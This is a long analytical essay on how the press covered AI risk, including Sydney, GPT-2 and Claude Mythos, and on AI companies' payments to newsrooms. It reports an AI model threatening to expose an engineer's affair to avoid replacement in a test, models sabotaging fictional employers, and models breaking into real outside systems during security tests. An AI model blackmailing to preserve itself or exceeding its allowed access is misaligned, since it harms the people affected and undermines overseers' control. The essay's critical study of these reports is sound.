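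A reporter discovered Sydney's behavior himself, but two years later an AI company published the alarming result and reporters had to summarize it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's 120-page *System Card* (2025) included, for the first time, a detailed assessment of whether the models behaved as their makers intended.

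One part of it concerned blackmail in a constructed test with no real target. Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it invented emails, according to the passage Willison quoted on his blog. The emails implied that another AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic then prompted the model to consider what to do next, Quartz reported, and the model often threatened to reveal the affair.

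The Decoder reported that the model chose blackmail in 84% of test runs, even when Anthropic told it that the replacement would have similar values. That rate applies to this scenario and does not measure how often the model would blackmail an ordinary user. Fortune (2025) called the test "highly contrived" because it gave the model a goal like survival and denied it ethical options.

Several headlines left out that it was a test:

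- Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) described an ability, which is accurate, but not the circumstances.
- Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* turned a character in invented emails into the model's real makers.
- The Decoder's headline stated that the model had blackmailed an engineer, as though it were an event.
- Fortune's headline did not mention a test either.

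PC Gamer's headline, *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail*, added "84% of rollouts". A rollout is one run of a test, but many readers of a gaming site would not know that. The article began by asking whether the story was clickbait and answered, "Actually, no." Notebookcheck, a laptop review site, included the word "tests" in its headline, which shows that the word could fit.

The articles themselves were clearer that the test was fictional. Axios explained that the emails were fictional, and Ynetnews described the test as fictional and carefully crafted. Fortune used the phrase "fictional test" in the summary above its article. The article's opening sentence said only that the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced", but the next sentence explained the scenario. Anyone who read a few paragraphs of these articles would have understood that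 Anthropic had set up the situation.

Many people don't get that far. On Upworthy, more than 98% of showings ended without a click, and anyone who noticed a headline but didn't click learned only what was in it. Six outlets are too few to estimate how often the press omitted the test, but they show that the error tends to occur in headlines, while reporters put the qualification in the article.

The next month, Anthropic published a larger study that tested 16 leading models from several companies in simulated workplaces. It found that models from every major provider would sometimes blackmail or leak secrets. VentureBeat opened its report by describing models that "demonstrated a willingness to actively sabotage their employers". The employers were fictional, but the report did not use the word "simulated" until its second paragraph.

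Anthropic's own language was not much calmer. It compared such a model to an insider threat, a trusted coworker who suddenly turns against the company. But it also said that it had deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals, that the models preferred ethical means when they had them, and that it knew of no such cases in real use. The comparison is easier to turn into a headline than these qualifications. Suspicious readers could add that the company gains from looking both honest and powerful, as critics have said of other warnings from AI companies.

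In *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, written for the technology site Ars Technica, Edwards (2025) argued that the sensational framing of headlines like these hid "design flaws dressed up as intentional guile". A model that has learned to pursue a goal by any means will produce threats in a scenario where threats work, even without a scheming character behind them.

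Whether an AI system threatens users out of guile or because of bad design matters for how people imagine AI, but less for safety. Anthropic concluded that current training did not reliably prevent this behavior, and someone whose email assistant threatened them would have the same problem either way.

### Whether doom sells

The most persistent critic of this coverage is Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies technology journalism. In *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (Techdirt, April 2023), she found it funny that a British tabloid ran the headline "Attack of the psycho chatbot", but complained that prestigious outlets had adopted the same tone. Her example was a guest essay in the *Times* called "If we don't master AI, it will master us".

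Weiss-Blatt blamed incentives, and journalists she interviewed partly agreed. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Ryan Heath, then at Axios, told her it didn't surprise him "that the negative scenario gets more clicks". The article also quotes a complaint that competition discourages in-depth or nuanced reporting. She later wrote *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* with two policy analysts, one of whom works for the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology. The paper argues that extreme rhetoric about AI also affects policy, but acknowledges that AI raises serious issues.

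Many people in the industry share her view. According to Nieman Lab, computer scientists at private companies complain of "relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with 'killer robots'". These scientists have an interest in better press, and it would take studies that count articles to establish whether AI coverage is mostly negative. Heath has no such interest in better press and had presumably seen traffic figures, but he gave his impression as a working journalist, without numbers.

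The Sydney case only partly fits the theory. Many reporters wrote rave reviews on 8 February, when they would have looked for disasters if only doom drew clicks. Roose's first column expressed awe and his second expressed fear, and both are more interesting than a report that a search engine has improved somewhat and still makes mistakes. Readers may therefore be more likely to click on strong reactions of either kind, which would explain why the same outlets exaggerate both AI's benefits and its dangers.

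Heath also explained negative stories by saying that praising a company for its AI holds nobody to account. This makes the motive hard to establish from the stories themselves. An editor chasing clicks and an editor trying to protect the public would both have run the Sydney column and covered the blackmail test. They would differ on details that affect clicks but have no value as a warning, such as leaving "in a test" out of a headline. Publishing a complete transcript, including the parts where the reporter looks manipulative, suggests a motive to protect the public because it lets readers dispute the column.

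The case for such stories depends on the faults being real. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, found a complaint about rude replies from a Bing chatbot, which a user in India had posted on a Microsoft forum on 23 November 2022. One reply told the user, "You are either ignorant or stubborn." Microsoft had tested Sydney in India before the launch, as Mollman reported, so it had a public warning almost three months before Roose's column. Scott told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He may be right, but a user outside the lab had already discovered them. Microsoft made no visible change after the forum post, but its limit on every conversation coincided with days of bad publicity.

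Publicity about misbehaving chatbots can also make companies too cautious. In *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, written a year after his column on Sydney, Roose called that column probably the most consequential thing he would ever write. Politicians had mentioned it in congressional hearings. He believed it had led other companies to strip the personality from their chatbots, and he had heard that engineers at one company made "don't break up Kevin Roose's marriage" their top priority for a release. He thought Microsoft had been right to rein Sydney in but regretted that the backlash had made chatbots so bland. Roose is not the best judge of his own influence, and he acknowledged that companies had commercial reasons for caution, since their corporate customers would not tolerate outbursts.

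Headlines about the blackmail test may discourage companies from disclosing such results. Nobody outside Anthropic would have known about the test if the company had not described it. A few days after the release, Fortune argued that the right word for the report was "transparent" and asked whether the backlash would make other companies less open. Anthropic, at least, was not deterred, since it published its larger study a month later. But a company that publishes nothing avoids such headlines, and the press rarely covers a missing report as much as an alarming one.

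Later events have made the alarm look less foolish. In October 2026, CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* described a "barrage of reports" about AI agents defying the people who made them. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026). A configuration error had connected a simulated exercise to the internet, and the models discounted signs that the systems were real. A reader who concluded from the 2025 headlines that models might do harm in pursuit of a goal had the right general idea, although these cases didn't involve blackmail and don't make the headlines accurate.

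### Clicks and subscriptions

A subscription business might reward different stories. Readers decide whether to click after seeing a headline, but they decide whether to renew after months of reading, by which time misleading headlines may have annoyed them. If so, outlets that depend on subscriptions should be more likely to include the words "in a test" in their headlines.

The evidence for this is thin. *The New York Times* and Stratechery both depend heavily on subscribers, and both covered Sydney extensively. Thompson wrote about Bing four days in a row and told readers he would not have done so unless it was worth it. He gave subscribers long extracts from his conversations and an enthusiastic discussion of how a language model might settle into a persona, and the *Times* published a complete transcript. Clicks alone would hardly have justified this much detail. Still, both outlets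 led with the drama, and two publications are too few to show whether they included the detail because of their subscribers or the writers' own interests. A better test would compare headlines for the same AI story at outlets that do and don't charge readers, and count how many in each group mention the circumstances.

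## Models held back as dangerous: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos in 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but refused to release it, saying it was too dangerous. Anthropic did the same with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By contrast, Anthropic was selling the model it used in its blackmail test to the public. Journalists had found Sydney's faults by chatting with it, but most of what they knew about GPT-2 and Mythos came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

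### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word. In *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and disinformation. OpenAI released a much smaller version instead and called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure".

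OpenAI gave some journalists an early look at GPT-2 under an embargo. Matt Gardner, a language-processing researcher, complained in a tweet reproduced by The Next Web that no researcher he knew of had seen the large model, "but journalists did". He thought OpenAI had deliberately exaggerated the story. The first articles came from people who could see that the model wrote fluently but had no good way to judge whether it would be useful to spammers.

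*Wired* covered GPT-2 under the headline "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and another headline read "Brace for the robot apocalypse". According to an essay on Zeus News, nearly every news site soon had its own version, usually a paraphrase of the first articles, so the number of stories did not reflect the amount of evidence. OpenAI had described a concern and an experiment, but many readers would have seen only the words "too dangerous".

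Some researchers were scornful, including Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning professor who accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. EFF, the digital rights group, thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better even if it was right to withhold the model, and that hinting at dangers without evidence was also risky. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told critics that the company was partly trying to start a conversation about who should assess such risks and how.

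GPT-2 was a real technical advance. A former OpenAI intern recalled in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that in late 2016 it was hard to find a single plausible sentence in a model's output. Two years later GPT-2 produced a whole story about English-speaking unicorns, and the intern was "pretty shocked". But a model can write well without being dangerous, and OpenAI had published much less evidence about GPT-2's dangers than about its writing ability.

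In May 2019 OpenAI replaced its refusal to release the full GPT-2 with a "staged release" of progressively larger versions. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% of the full size, the next about a quarter, and the August version half. OpenAI's August report, summarized in *How to Share Dangerous AI*, said its partners had found that GPT-2's output could be as credible as *New York Times* articles. OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions already out, and it knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. In November it released the full model, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", as The Verge (2019) reported. Other developers had released larger models by then, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule mainly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

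This outcome counts against the headlines more than against OpenAI's statement, which expressed only concern. It doesn't prove that the full model was harmless, because for most of those nine months the public had only smaller versions, and OpenAI was the main party looking for misuse. The five replications do show that one company could not keep the technology from other skilled groups for long by withholding it. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, explains that they normally share their models. Withholding one was therefore news, whatever the model could do.

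### What Anthropic announced

News of Claude Mythos Preview came out two weeks early, when a badly configured website exposed a draft blog post. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Vulnerabilities are software flaws that an attacker could use to crash a system or break into it. Anthropic warned that others would soon have models as capable, and that the fallout "could be severe".

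Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. It offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay. It also gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. It did not plan to release this model to the public, although it hoped to sell equally capable ones once it had better safeguards.

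Anthropic told US officials about Claude Mythos at least a month before the announcement, according to an Axios report cited in Nolan's (2026) *Fortune* article, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*.

### What reporters could check

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave Anthropic's technical account on the day of the announcement. The company could discuss only a few of the flaws the model had found, because more than 99% had no fix yet and describing them would have helped attackers. One it did discuss was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Carlini and colleagues admitted that being unable to describe the rest made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

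Anthropic published hashes of its documents about the flaws instead of the details. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can confirm that the company already had it in April. The hashes don't show how serious the flaws are, but Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

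The best outside evidence in April came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had early access to the model. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could do before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the test to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

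Two security firms gave reporters reasons to doubt Anthropic's claims about Mythos. AISLE showed that openly available models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted, but its researchers gave those models the short passages of code that contained the flaws, while Mythos had searched whole programs. VulnCheck searched the public register of software flaws and found 40 entries credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of which was explicitly attributed to Project Glasswing. But over 99% of the findings were still secret, so a low count was likely whether or not the claims were true.

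### How the coverage differed

The *New York Times* ran its news report under the headline "Anthropic Claims Its New A.I. Model, Mythos, Is a Cybersecurity 'Reckoning'". The short extract in mrgiorgi (2026) shows how much the story relied on the company, though the word "Claims" in the headline attributed the opinion to Anthropic. The paper's opinion page was less careful. Thomas Friedman set aside a column on the war with Iran to write about a "stunning advance", under a headline that called Anthropic's restraint "a Terrifying Warning Sign". In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport objected to the alarm. In Britain, *Anthropic's Mythos AI heralds a new era of cybersecurity warfare* (Naughton, 2026) called the model a "world-class hacker" and its arrival a "bombshell".

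The security press was more restrained. CSO Online's *Behind the Mythos hype, Glasswing has just one confirmed CVE* (2026) reported VulnCheck's count of confirmed CVEs (entries in the public register of software flaws), but also quoted a security specialist who thought the model's skill at turning flaws into attacks was new and would spread. Help Net Security's headline, *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, covered both the capabilities and the limits that the British institute found.

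Nolan's *Fortune* article took a different line from both. Its headline said the real risks "may already be out there", because attackers could already do much of the damage with public models. Nolan explained the AISLE test and its weakness, reported that some analysts saw the limited release as marketing, and quoted a lawyer worried about how much the public had to rely on a few private companies' judgment. Nolan could report all this by phoning people outside Anthropic, without special access.

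Some of those outsiders had interests of their own. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Casey Newton disclosed that his fiancé worked at Anthropic and said this was one reason he had sought other opinions. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who works for a security company, told him that the project was "a big deal, and really necessary". Security companies sell more when customers are afraid. Newton also quoted an executive at Cisco, which was a partner in the project. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor, said that security vendors and corporate security chiefs had a rational incentive to stress the worst outcomes. He also said that a large fraction of his fellow professors thought Mythos was "pretty much what was expected".

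The differences among outlets fit what their readers wanted, since security staff needed to know what to repair that week and general readers wanted to know whether to worry. The differences also fit what the reporters knew, since a writer who has covered software flaws for years knows where to find the public register of them. The April articles are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and the pull of alarming headlines may also have played a part.

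### The company as the main source

In both cases the company was the main source for the claim of danger, controlled the evidence for it, and gained attention from it. There could be a good reason to withhold evidence, because publishing thousands of unrepaired flaws would have been reckless, but a company that was exaggerating could give the same reason.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a new model is dangerous. A company would announce a danger 90% of the time if the model were dangerous, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because the announcement brings publicity either way. After reading the announcement, the reader should think the chance of danger is

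0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

The announcement has raised the reader's estimate that the model is dangerous only from 50% to 60%. Suppose independent testers would report alarming results for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. An alarming report would then raise the odds from 1.5:1 to 12:1, or about 92%. An article that adds one independent test is therefore far more useful to readers than ten that repeat the announcement, even if all ten quote the company accurately.

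In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus praised Anthropic for some restraint but passed on a friend's view that government oversight was necessary because nobody could separate real concern from fear used as marketing. The problem is less hopeless than that, as the British institute's test shows. The institute, a government body, checked part of the claim within weeks, though only because Anthropic let it.

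### The case that the warnings were marketing

Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology at Virginia Tech, gave the best-known general version of this criticism in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He argued that critics often accept a seller's claims about a product's power and turn the promised benefits into threats, which he called "criti-hype". A columnist who warns that a chatbot will control everyone's opinions has assumed that the chatbot is extraordinarily persuasive, which is what its maker would like investors to believe. By this argument, the "robot apocalypse" headline helped OpenAI.

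The security expert Schneier (2026) made a similar complaint about Mythos in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, six days after the announcement. He called it "very much a PR play" and said reporters were "breathlessly repeating Anthropic's talking points". He noted that OpenAI, presumably to recover some attention, soon announced that it too had a model it would not release to the general public.

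Marcus's *The revenge of Claude Mythos* points out that Anthropic's valuation rose after the alarm, and that the model was on sale two months later with some guardrails added. The dates look awkward for the company. On 22 May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. The public version went on sale 18 days later, on 9 June, according to mythos.one, a third-party site about the model.

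However, according to the same site, the version on sale differs from the one Anthropic had held back in that it passes high-risk requests, including those about cybersecurity, to an older and weaker model. An unrestricted version stayed limited to approved users. The June release weakens the impression some coverage gave that Mythos was too dangerous to release at all. But Anthropic had said in April that it meant to sell models of this strength eventually.

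Warnings also have drawbacks for the companies that issue them. Anthropic gave up two months of public sales of its best model while rivals were selling theirs. It also drew regulators' attention. Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) reported that by early May the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models. In 2019, OpenAI had likewise urged governments to track AI capabilities and testified in Congress about AI-generated media. A company that wanted only publicity could have sought it in ways that didn't invite legislation.

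These costs are not conclusive. Large companies may welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A two-month delay is short, and Anthropic's partners were the sort of customers it most wanted. Reuters judged that the announcement had raised both the company's stature and the perceived threat, and that parts of the US government had "clamored for access". Martin told *Scientific American* that organizations rarely suffer commercially "by predicting calamity".

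The more important reply is that a claim can help its maker and still be true. Schneier called the announcement a publicity play, but in the same post he wrote that everyone panicking about AI and hacking was right about the problem, if not about the date. Vinsel argues that critics should check a seller's claim before building on it, which doesn't show that any particular warning is false.

### Counting the flaws

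In *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026), Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Security firms had assessed 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical in open-source software, and confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. The software's owners had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

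Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy about the data" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The evidence on this point favors Anthropic. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. Schneier did have a fair complaint that outsiders had to trust the company.

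Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher behind the April count, followed up almost five months after the launch in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). He compared Anthropic's total of 26,153 findings with its public ledger, which listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard gave a different number of fixes, 421. Among flaws rated by both the model and a program's maintainers, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. This casts doubt on the 89% agreement from April, which came from Anthropic's own contractors.

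The flaws were mostly real but often less severe than reporters had heard. The low number of repairs is a separate issue, since volunteers maintain much open-source software and several of them had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Garrity also found that in the first half of 2026, attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Only one of the attacks used a flaw from Project Glasswing. But Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reported from the same research that half of the flaws attackers used were first attacked within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 a year earlier.

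The 1.3% figure is weak evidence for either side. It covers flaws that defenders found and reported, while the April warning was about flaws that attackers would find themselves and keep secret. The rate would also be low if the project had worked and owners had repaired their software in time.

### Break-ins during tests, and the autumn attacks

Between July and September, AI companies disclosed incidents that are hard to explain as marketing. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5, a successor to the April model, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during a test (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026). Google confirmed the same of Gemini, which *The Indian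 Express* reported had broken into three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

Three rivals with different publicity strategies reported the same kind of event, which is much better evidence of real ability than one company's announcement. Their admissions could be read as advertising for a powerful product, but the companies also revealed to customers that they could not keep their own tests under control, and they exposed themselves to complaints from the firms their models had entered.

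The incidents bear only partly on the April warning, which was mainly about criminals using such a model. In the incidents, models did damage while following their testers' instructions. Nolan had covered this second danger in April, reporting Anthropic's statement that Mythos had sometimes used its hacking skills during safety tests in ways that surprised its creators. Most of the debate over hype ignored this danger.

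On 11 May, Google said it had caught a major cybercrime group that had used AI to discover an unknown flaw and was planning to exploit it widely. Google called it the first such case. In September, the security firm Recorded Future (2026) concluded that in most AI-assisted attacks in the first half of the year, AI had still added to criminals' existing methods instead of replacing them.

Reports of AI-assisted attacks then rose. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, and many probably involved AI (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, November 2026).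 On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (*Newsweek*, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, December 2026).

This largely refutes the idea that the danger was invented to sell a model, but it doesn't confirm the most frightening accounts. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. The attackers it described used cheap open models or illicitly resold access. Holding back Mythos may have given defenders some extra months, but it could not have prevented attacks made with other models, just as holding back GPT-2 did not stop five other groups from building it.

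### Which April coverage held up

Nolan's article has held up best. The risk was indeed "already out there" in public models, and a security researcher he quoted said that others would match Mythos "at least very soon". Newton's column has held up well for a similar reason. Stamos told him that defenders had "something like six months" before open models caught up at finding flaws and ransomware gangs could use them. The British agency dated the rise in attacks from September, five months later. One accurate forecast from someone with a stake in the subject may be luck, but this one was specific enough that events could have proved it wrong.

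The experts in *Scientific American* disagreed with one another, but they were also nearly right. Martin's opinion that Mythos mattered a great deal but probably wouldn't be "the end of the world" was still accurate in December.

The count of one confirmed flaw was accurate, and CSO Online reported that a full account would have to wait until July. But its headline contrasted the count with "the Mythos hype", which could lead readers to mistake a lack of publication for a lack of danger. Reuters made a milder version of the same mistake on 20 May, when it reported that fears were "looking overstated" after one month. Some of its sources did call the wider response overblown and doubted that Mythos would immediately give criminals new powers. But the article also quoted a man from a financial company who expected the remaining barriers to using such models to fall "pretty quickly".

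Friedman and Naughton were right that something important had happened, and Friedman's readers were better prepared for the autumn than anyone who had dismissed Mythos as publicity. But a reader of "a Terrifying Warning Sign" could not have known that the outside test of the model included no defenders, or that ordinary precautions would still work. Friedman was broadly right largely because Anthropic was. A columnist who trusted OpenAI in the same way in 2019 would have told readers to expect a flood of GPT-2 propaganda, which OpenAI looked for over nine months and never found.

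## Money from AI companies: licensing deals, grants and OpenAI's purchase of TBPN

OpenAI and Anthropic shaped the coverage of GPT-2 and Mythos mostly by deciding what reporters could see. AI companies also pay news organizations directly. They license articles and give newsrooms grants, and in April 2026 OpenAI bought the talk show TBPN. A license leaves the publisher in control of its newsroom. A newsroom usually has to spend a grant on something the donor wants, and an owner can replace the staff.

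### Licensing deals

An AI company that licenses articles may train its models on them, or let its chatbot quote and summarize them, usually with a link to the original. The publisher gets money and often free use of the company's software. OpenAI signed its first big agreement of this kind in 2023, with the Associated Press. Columbia Journalism Review suggested at the time that OpenAI might be making deals because several lawsuits accused it of copying material without permission. By January 2025, OpenAI had ties to 19 publishers and journalism organizations, according to Nieman Lab (2025).

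The best-known deal is between OpenAI and News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post* and *The Times* of London. The *Journal* reported in May 2024 that it could be worth more than $250 million over five years, including credits for OpenAI's software. A week later OpenAI signed deals with *The Atlantic* and Vox Media, which owns The Verge and Vox. Neither publisher disclosed the price. Staff unions at both objected that management had not consulted them.

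OpenAI's $50 million a year was about half of one percent of News Corp's annual revenue, which was about $10 billion at the time. The magazines that favored fund advertisers got 15% or more of their advertising revenue from fund companies, so by that standard News Corp should be at little risk of favoring OpenAI. The fee matters more to profit than to revenue, though, because licensing an existing article costs almost nothing. A small magazine with a proportionally larger deal would be at greater risk.

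Any temptation to go easy on OpenAI probably also grows as a contract nears its end. A company that has signed a five-year contract can't easily stop paying because of one article, so the risk from a critical story is to the renewal. If a damaging story added a 1 in 10,000 chance that OpenAI wouldn't renew a $250 million contract, the expected loss would be $25,000, and the story would need 2.5 million views at $10 per thousand to earn that back. These odds are invented, and no reporter would work them out, but an executive preparing to negotiate might have a rough sense of them.

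Publishers with deals have printed harsh stories about OpenAI. *The Atlantic*'s technology editor, Damon Beres, published "A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI" there on the day the magazine announced its agreement. Ten months after News Corp signed, the *Journal* ran Keach Hagey's book excerpt about Sam Altman misleading his board. Less than two weeks before its parent company's deal, Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their equity if they criticized the company. OpenAI signed anyway, which counts a little against the idea that it pays only friendly outlets.

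These examples rule out a contract that buys silence. They can't show whether the average story became slightly less critical, because critical stories that editors didn't assign don't appear in the published coverage.

Business executives can also end up producing coverage. Tani (2026), in *CEO's podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic*, reported that *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, a podcast hosted by The Atlantic's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, had caused friction at the magazine. The Atlantic sells articles to OpenAI. Thompson used to be a magazine editor and may be an excellent interviewer, but an editorial firewall can't protect listeners when the same person runs the business and hosts the show.

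Publishers that sign now may not get terms like News Corp's. In the Reuters Institute's survey, only a fifth of news executives expected substantial income from AI licensing. Google has less need to be generous than OpenAI did, because publishers rely on it for readers. *Trump Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* (The Information, June 2026) also covered Google pressuring publishers over licensing.

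### Grants

OpenAI's grants are much smaller than its license fees but go to newsrooms that need the money more. Most pass through two nonprofits. One of them, the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local news, got $5 million from OpenAI in 2023 and had passed some of it to 13 newsrooms by late 2024, according to Nieman Lab (2024). Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reported that OpenAI would add $5 million in cash and $3 million in software credits over two years.

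The Philadelphia-based Lenfest Institute, which supports local journalism, began an AI program in October 2024 with $10 million from OpenAI and Microsoft. Each company gave $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in software credits, according to the institute. The first five members were Chicago Public Media, *Newsday*, *The Minnesota Star Tribune*, *The Philadelphia Inquirer* and *The Seattle Times*. Each received $500,000 to employ an AI specialist for two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). Five more newsrooms joined later. *The Seattle Times* planned to use AI to help sell advertisements, and the *Star Tribune* planned to try out AI summaries and search tools.

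None of this money pays for articles about OpenAI, and it reaches newsrooms through the two nonprofits, so OpenAI is in a poor position to complain to an editor about a story. The money is more likely to affect newsrooms' habits. A newsroom that has built its archive search and ad sales on a company's software will find it awkward to drop that software, and its managers will have spent two years thinking of AI as a tool they need to adopt. Jim Friedlich, who runs the Lenfest Institute, said in OpenAI's announcement that the fellowships would help newsrooms "explore, implement and advocate for AI business solutions". A newspaper's technical staff ordinarily explore and implement software, but advocating for it is a strange job for a news organization to accept from the seller.

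Whether OpenAI gives the money for commercial reasons is disputed. Tom Rubin, its head of intellectual property and content, told Axios that the partnerships were consistent with its mission and showed that the technology could benefit society. The form of the gifts suggests that OpenAI also benefits commercially. The 2026 renewal is worth $8 million, of which $3 million is credits for OpenAI's own products. The credits cost the company less than their listed price and help new customers learn to use the products. OpenAI says it offers access to ChatGPT and its developer tools to all of the American Journalism Project's 50 or more newsrooms. It has also started a program for students at two journalism schools.

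Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, puts OpenAI's cash gifts to American newsrooms at $25 million over the last few years in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026). That makes OpenAI the largest corporate supporter of journalism in the country. The total covers the two nonprofits and OpenAI's own People First AI Fund, but leaves out some large one-off gifts. Microsoft and Google have given far less, and Anthropic had given nothing. Tofel believes that the motive is not altruistic and that OpenAI almost certainly regards the money internally as marketing and public relations, which may also help to blunt demands for regulation and taxes.

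He wouldn't refuse it. Tofel says he would have taken a check from the Koch family's conservative donors at ProPublica, since a newsroom that vets its donors raises doubts about whether it can cover the ones it rejects. His advice is practical:

- Newsrooms should assume the money will stop, as Facebook's did.
- A newsroom that builds something with the money should name the AI company to readers, and not only the nonprofit that passed the money on.
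- Anyone who takes the money should spend "commensurately" on holding AI companies to account.

The last of these would cost the most, and Tofel's only suggestion for checking that it happens is that colleagues point out one another's compromises. Both nonprofits have occasionally been his consulting clients, which might have made him gentler about them but hardly explains his harsh criticism of OpenAI.

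OpenAI was worth $852 billion after its funding round in the spring of 2026, so $25 million is about 0.003% of its value. Tofel notes that OpenAI spent roughly as much on one congressional primary in Manhattan as it had given newsrooms over the years through Lenfest. But for a nonprofit with six reporters, a grant of a few hundred thousand dollars can determine whether it employs five or seven. During the railway and dot-com booms, the press depended on advertisers, who also depended on the press to reach investors. OpenAI, by contrast, could end all its newsroom grants with little effect on its business.

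In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to fund four new local newsrooms at Axios, in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. Nieman Lab described it as the first time the company had paid for newsrooms directly. Axios' chief executive, Jim VandeHei, had told *New York* magazine the year before that he disliked the "welfare-state mentality of companies begging OpenAI and Google for money". Axios covers OpenAI closely and often gets its news first, including the renewal of the American Journalism Project grant. It also published one of the most damaging stories of 2026 about the company, the November report that many employees doubt its strongest models can be released safely. An outlet can evidently take a company's money, have close access to it and still report critically on it, at least when the people getting the scoops and the people getting the grants work on different things.

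### OpenAI buys TBPN

TBPN, short for Technology Business Programming Network, is a live talk show that streams for three hours every weekday. John Coogan and Jordi Hays, two technology entrepreneurs with no background in journalism, started it in October 2024 as the Technology Brothers Podcast. They comment on the day's news, give executives friendly interviews and bang a gong when a start-up raises money. On 2 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had bought the show.

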